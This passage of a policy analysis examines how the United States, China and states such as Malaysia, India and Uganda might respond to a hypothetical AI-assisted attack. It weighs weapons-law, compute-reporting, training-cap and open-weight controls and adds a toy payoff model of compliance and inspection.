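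The United States and China have agreed on less, but they make most of the models in question. After their September summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about its models. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

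In Shenzhen the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said competition between the countries would not affect this agreement. The agreement puts no duties on other countries, and the announcements of the incident channel do not mention warning them. If a model attacked Jakarta's hospitals, American and Chinese officials might be discussing the attack before Indonesia knew whose model it was.

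Incident reporting appears in all these proposals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, both asked the Council for it. Reporting would probably be the easiest measure to adopt after an attack, because governments want to know what happened and it takes nothing away from buyers. Companies might resist it more than developing countries would.

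### Four controls and three kinds of state

A government's support for "binding controls" means little until it knows which controls are proposed. The ratings in this table are judgements about the months after a serious attack, based on each country's interests and how it has treated earlier controls. Malaysia represents states that host many data centres, India represents large states building their own models, and Uganda represents low-income importers.

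| Control | Malaysia | India | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminalising AI-assisted weapons work | Likely | Likely, in its own wording | Likely |
| Reporting large compute | Likely if its own ministry holds the data | Likely for commercial sites | Likely if somebody else pays |
| Licensing or capping training | Possible if rival hosts face the same rule | Unlikely unless the leaders slow down first | Likely |
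| Restricting open-weight releases | Possible for the most dangerous models | Possible for the most dangerous models | Unlikely without a replacement |

#### Criminalising AI-assisted weapons work

A parliament could make it a crime to use an AI system to help design, produce or spread a biological or chemical weapon. Many countries would need only a short amendment to the laws they passed under Resolution 1540. After a deadly attack, ministers would find it very hard to explain to the public why they had voted against such a law.

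The definition would need care because a vaccine researcher may ask an AI model many of the same questions as a poisoner. The law should therefore depend on intent, or on work without a required permit. India would insist on writing its own version, as it did with its 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction. Uganda could pass a model law quickly but would need outside help to recover a suspect's deleted chatbot conversations.

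This control would do the least to prevent an attack. An extra offence will not deter a group prepared to kill thousands, though it might let police arrest its members earlier.

#### Reporting large compute

A reporting rule would require data-centre operators to verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power and report them to the authorities. Malaysia was already considering a law to oversee data centres before anyone proposed a global rule. Its main concern would be who received the reports. If they all reached Washington, a rule meant for safety would also reveal to American officials which Chinese companies rent computers in Johor, and Malaysia could lose those tenants. It would be more willing to accept a rule that let its own ministry keep the reports and share them when another state showed evidence of a crime.

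India would probably report its commercial computers and leave out its military ones, much as it opened only some of its reactors to inspectors in 2008. The coalition would have to decide whether partial information was better than none. The rule would cost Uganda little beyond the wages of the officials in charge.

All three governments could ask how the rule would have stopped the attack. If the attackers had run a published model on a few chips, the rule would not have stopped them, though it would still help detect the training of more dangerous models later.

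#### Licensing or capping training

Regulators usually measure a training run by the total number of operations it uses. Under its AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. A cluster of 760 H100s, about the size at which the American remote-use rule of November 2026 applies, would need roughly a year to reach the European threshold. The Abilene data centre, with computing power equal to about a million H100s, could in principle reach it in seven hours.

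A licence would require a developer to get approval before starting a training run above some threshold, while a cap would forbid such runs. Either rule would have almost no direct effect on Uganda, and slower progress at the frontier might give its universities and companies time to catch up. Malaysia would care about losing customers to other host countries. It could accept a licence required in both Texas and Johor, but probably not one that exempted American sites.

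India would be the hardest of the three to persuade. A cap that let the United States and China keep their powerful models but stopped India from training its own would resemble the 1967 cut-off that has kept India out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A cap high enough for Indian companies to keep growing would be different, because it would bind American and Chinese companies first. Pakistan's foreign minister made much the same distinction in September.

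The main obstacle, however, is the United States. Kratsios told the Council in September that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Unless an attack changed the American position, India might never have to decide whether to accept a cap.

#### Restricting open-weight releases

A broad ban on publishing capable models would leave Uganda worse off than any of the other three controls would, because Uganda would lose free models that no foreign government can switch off. Malaysia would lose them too but could more easily pay for American services. India would lose both models to build on and the right to publish its own.

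Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defended open models before the Council although AI agents had attacked his company in July. He said the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. A ban might increase that asymmetry, because criminals could keep copies of old models while a hospital's security staff lost access to new ones. His argument is weaker for biology than for software, because a program that finds a security flaw can also help fix it, but a recipe for a pathogen doesn't show how to make a vaccine.

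A narrower rule would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and publish only those that passed. India and Malaysia might accept this if their own scientists took part in the tests. Uganda would need affordable access to another model of similar quality, particularly if the best Chinese models failed.

### The arithmetic of signing without applying

Invented numbers can help compare the three choices. Suppose a government expects that applying a strict control would prevent harm to its own people worth 2 and avoid a penalty worth 3, such as the loss of a trade preference. Compliance would cost 1, and the government would give up technology worth 8. Refusing is the baseline, valued at 0.

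A government that applies the rule then gets 2 + 3 − 1 − 8 = −4. If signing is enough to escape the penalty, a government that signs and does nothing gets 3, because it gives up no technology and hires no inspectors but also prevents no harm. Signing without applying the rule is therefore the best choice, and applying it is worse than openly refusing.

The coalition could offer governments that apply the rule access to AI worth 5. Applying would then be worth 1, which is better than refusing but still below the 3 from signing without applying. If the coalition gave every signatory the same access, signing without applying would be worth 8, so an unconditional offer would make evasion more attractive.

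| Invented case | Apply | Sign only | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology lost, no access offered | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| Access offered to those that apply | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Same access, with reliable inspection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable inspection, no access offered | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| No technology lost, no access, no inspection | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Inspection changes the result because the government then escapes the penalty only if it applies the rule. The payoff from signing without applying the rule falls to 0, and applying it becomes the best option, at 1. But without access, applying the rule is still worth −4 under inspection, so the government would do nothing or refuse. With these numbers, the coalition needs both inspection and access.

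Real inspectors would miss some violations. If they catch a government with probability q, signing only is worth 3 × (1 − q), so applying the controls is the better choice only if q is above two-thirds. Doubling the penalty to 6 would raise the value of applying them to 4 and lower the required detection rate to one-third. Without inspection, a larger penalty would not help, because a government that merely signed would escape it too.

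It is much easier to get countries to apply a control that takes no technology away. With no access offered and no inspection, applying yields 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, against 3 for signing only. A law against AI-assisted weapons work comes close to this case, as did most of Resolution 1373. But the margin is small. If the burden of compliance for a poor country were 3 instead of 1, applying would yield only 2, and signing only would again be the better choice. The coalition could reverse that by paying for the lawyers and inspectors.

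An attack would probably raise a government's estimate of the harm averted. For the strict control, with no access and no inspection, that estimate would have to rise from 2 to more than 9 before the government did better by applying the control than by signing it without applying it. Even a frightened government might not raise its estimate that much, because policing its own data centres mostly protects other countries.

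The example assumes that a government has one set of preferences, but officials in any government disagree. A trade minister may be most concerned about losing chips, while an interior minister may be more concerned about deaths. Even if a rule leaves a government worse off, it may apply the rule because it or its voters believe the rule is right. The numbers are more useful for showing which terms matter than for predicting what Malaysia would do.

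### Where the attack happens and whose model it was

An attack in New York would probably lead to the fastest American proposal, as in 2001. Many governments would want to show solidarity, and few would want to oppose the United States so soon afterward. But an American draft would attract suspicion if it included chip restrictions that Washington had wanted before the attack.

If the victims were in Nairobi or Jakarta, developing countries could draft the first text themselves. That would largely answer their complaint that others write the rules, and the Non-Aligned Movement would find it hard to dismiss a Kenyan resolution as a Western pretext. However, Washington might see less reason to change its policy after an attack abroad. If the attack used a contagious pathogen, that difference would quickly disappear as the disease spread. Attention would also turn to vaccines, and Indonesia's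 quarrel over flu samples suggests that poor countries would want guaranteed doses before they discussed controls on data centres.

The source of the model would affect who was blamed. Suppose the attackers had used an American model hosted by its developer. The company would have their account details and perhaps their conversations, and it could block that kind of use within hours. Other governments would reasonably ask why Malaysia should report its data centres when an American company had failed to police its own service. Brazil and Türkiye would probably demand that the companies be regulated, and the United States might prefer to handle it under its own laws.

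If the attack used a Chinese open-weight model, Washington would probably demand tighter chip controls and an end to China's open-weight releases, since Bessent already says that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If China agreed to stop the releases, importers that had done nothing wrong would suffer much of the loss.

If the attackers had rented computers in Johor, the pressure would fall on Malaysia. It might accept reporting and inspection within days to keep its investors, even if it thought the rule was unfair. In November 2026, Singapore took no more than a day to offer American officials help with checks, even though nobody had died.

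It might take much longer to find out which model the attackers had used, or whether AI had made any difference. A week after the September 2001 attacks, somebody began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI did not publicly name its final suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, until 2008. If the Council had written a rule on anthrax in the first month, it might well have aimed it at foreign terrorists. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help resolve questions about a model sooner, but only if the country whose company made it was willing to share embarrassing evidence.

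If the sponsors brought a text to the Council within three weeks, it would meet little organised opposition, but it could contain only measures that diplomats already knew how to draft, most likely a criminal ban and incident reporting. Reporting of large compute might follow within months if governments could reuse the American or European threshold. Caps on training and limits on open models would probably take longer, and by then ministers would again be thinking about investment and jobs. A coalition that wanted these stricter controls would do better to negotiate a draft with Malaysia and India before any attack.

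### From a quick yes to a refusal

Quick acceptance is most plausible if a pathogen kills people on several continents, investigators can show how AI helped, and the Council votes on a short text with a criminal ban and a duty to report incidents. Importers would keep their access to chips and models under this text. The United States could support it without limiting its companies, and Russia could apply it through national law. All seven non-aligned members voted for a far more demanding resolution in 2001. But a text this easy to accept would also be weak, since the next attackers would still have the same models and computers.

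Conditional acceptance is the most likely response to the costlier controls, because governments with something to bargain with have responded that way before. India and China joined the Montreal Protocol after the other parties had promised money, and Malaysia told its data centres to follow the American chip rule while it kept negotiating. After an attack, governments in this position would probably accept compute reporting and perhaps licences, but they would ask for equal treatment of American sites, an expiry date for the rule, and chips or models that the supplier could not withdraw at will. Bargaining may take too long, however. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took almost three years to agree on a fund, and an offer that persuades Malaysia may arrive long after the fear caused by the attack has faded.

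Refusal would be most defensible if the attackers had used an American company's hosted model and the coalition responded by banning open-weight releases and tightening chip licences abroad. These controls would punish countries that had no part in the attack, leave the company's failure to American law, and take away models that hospitals in poor countries could run on their own computers. A government could refuse on those grounds and still take the deaths seriously. It would have a stronger case if the United States had vetoed limits on its own companies.

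This kind of refusal would be easier under a treaty, which a state can decline to join. To refuse a Security Council decision, a state would have to publicly defy the UN Charter soon after a massacre, when it could instead comply only on paper. No government openly rejected Resolution 1373, and even North Korea submitted a report.
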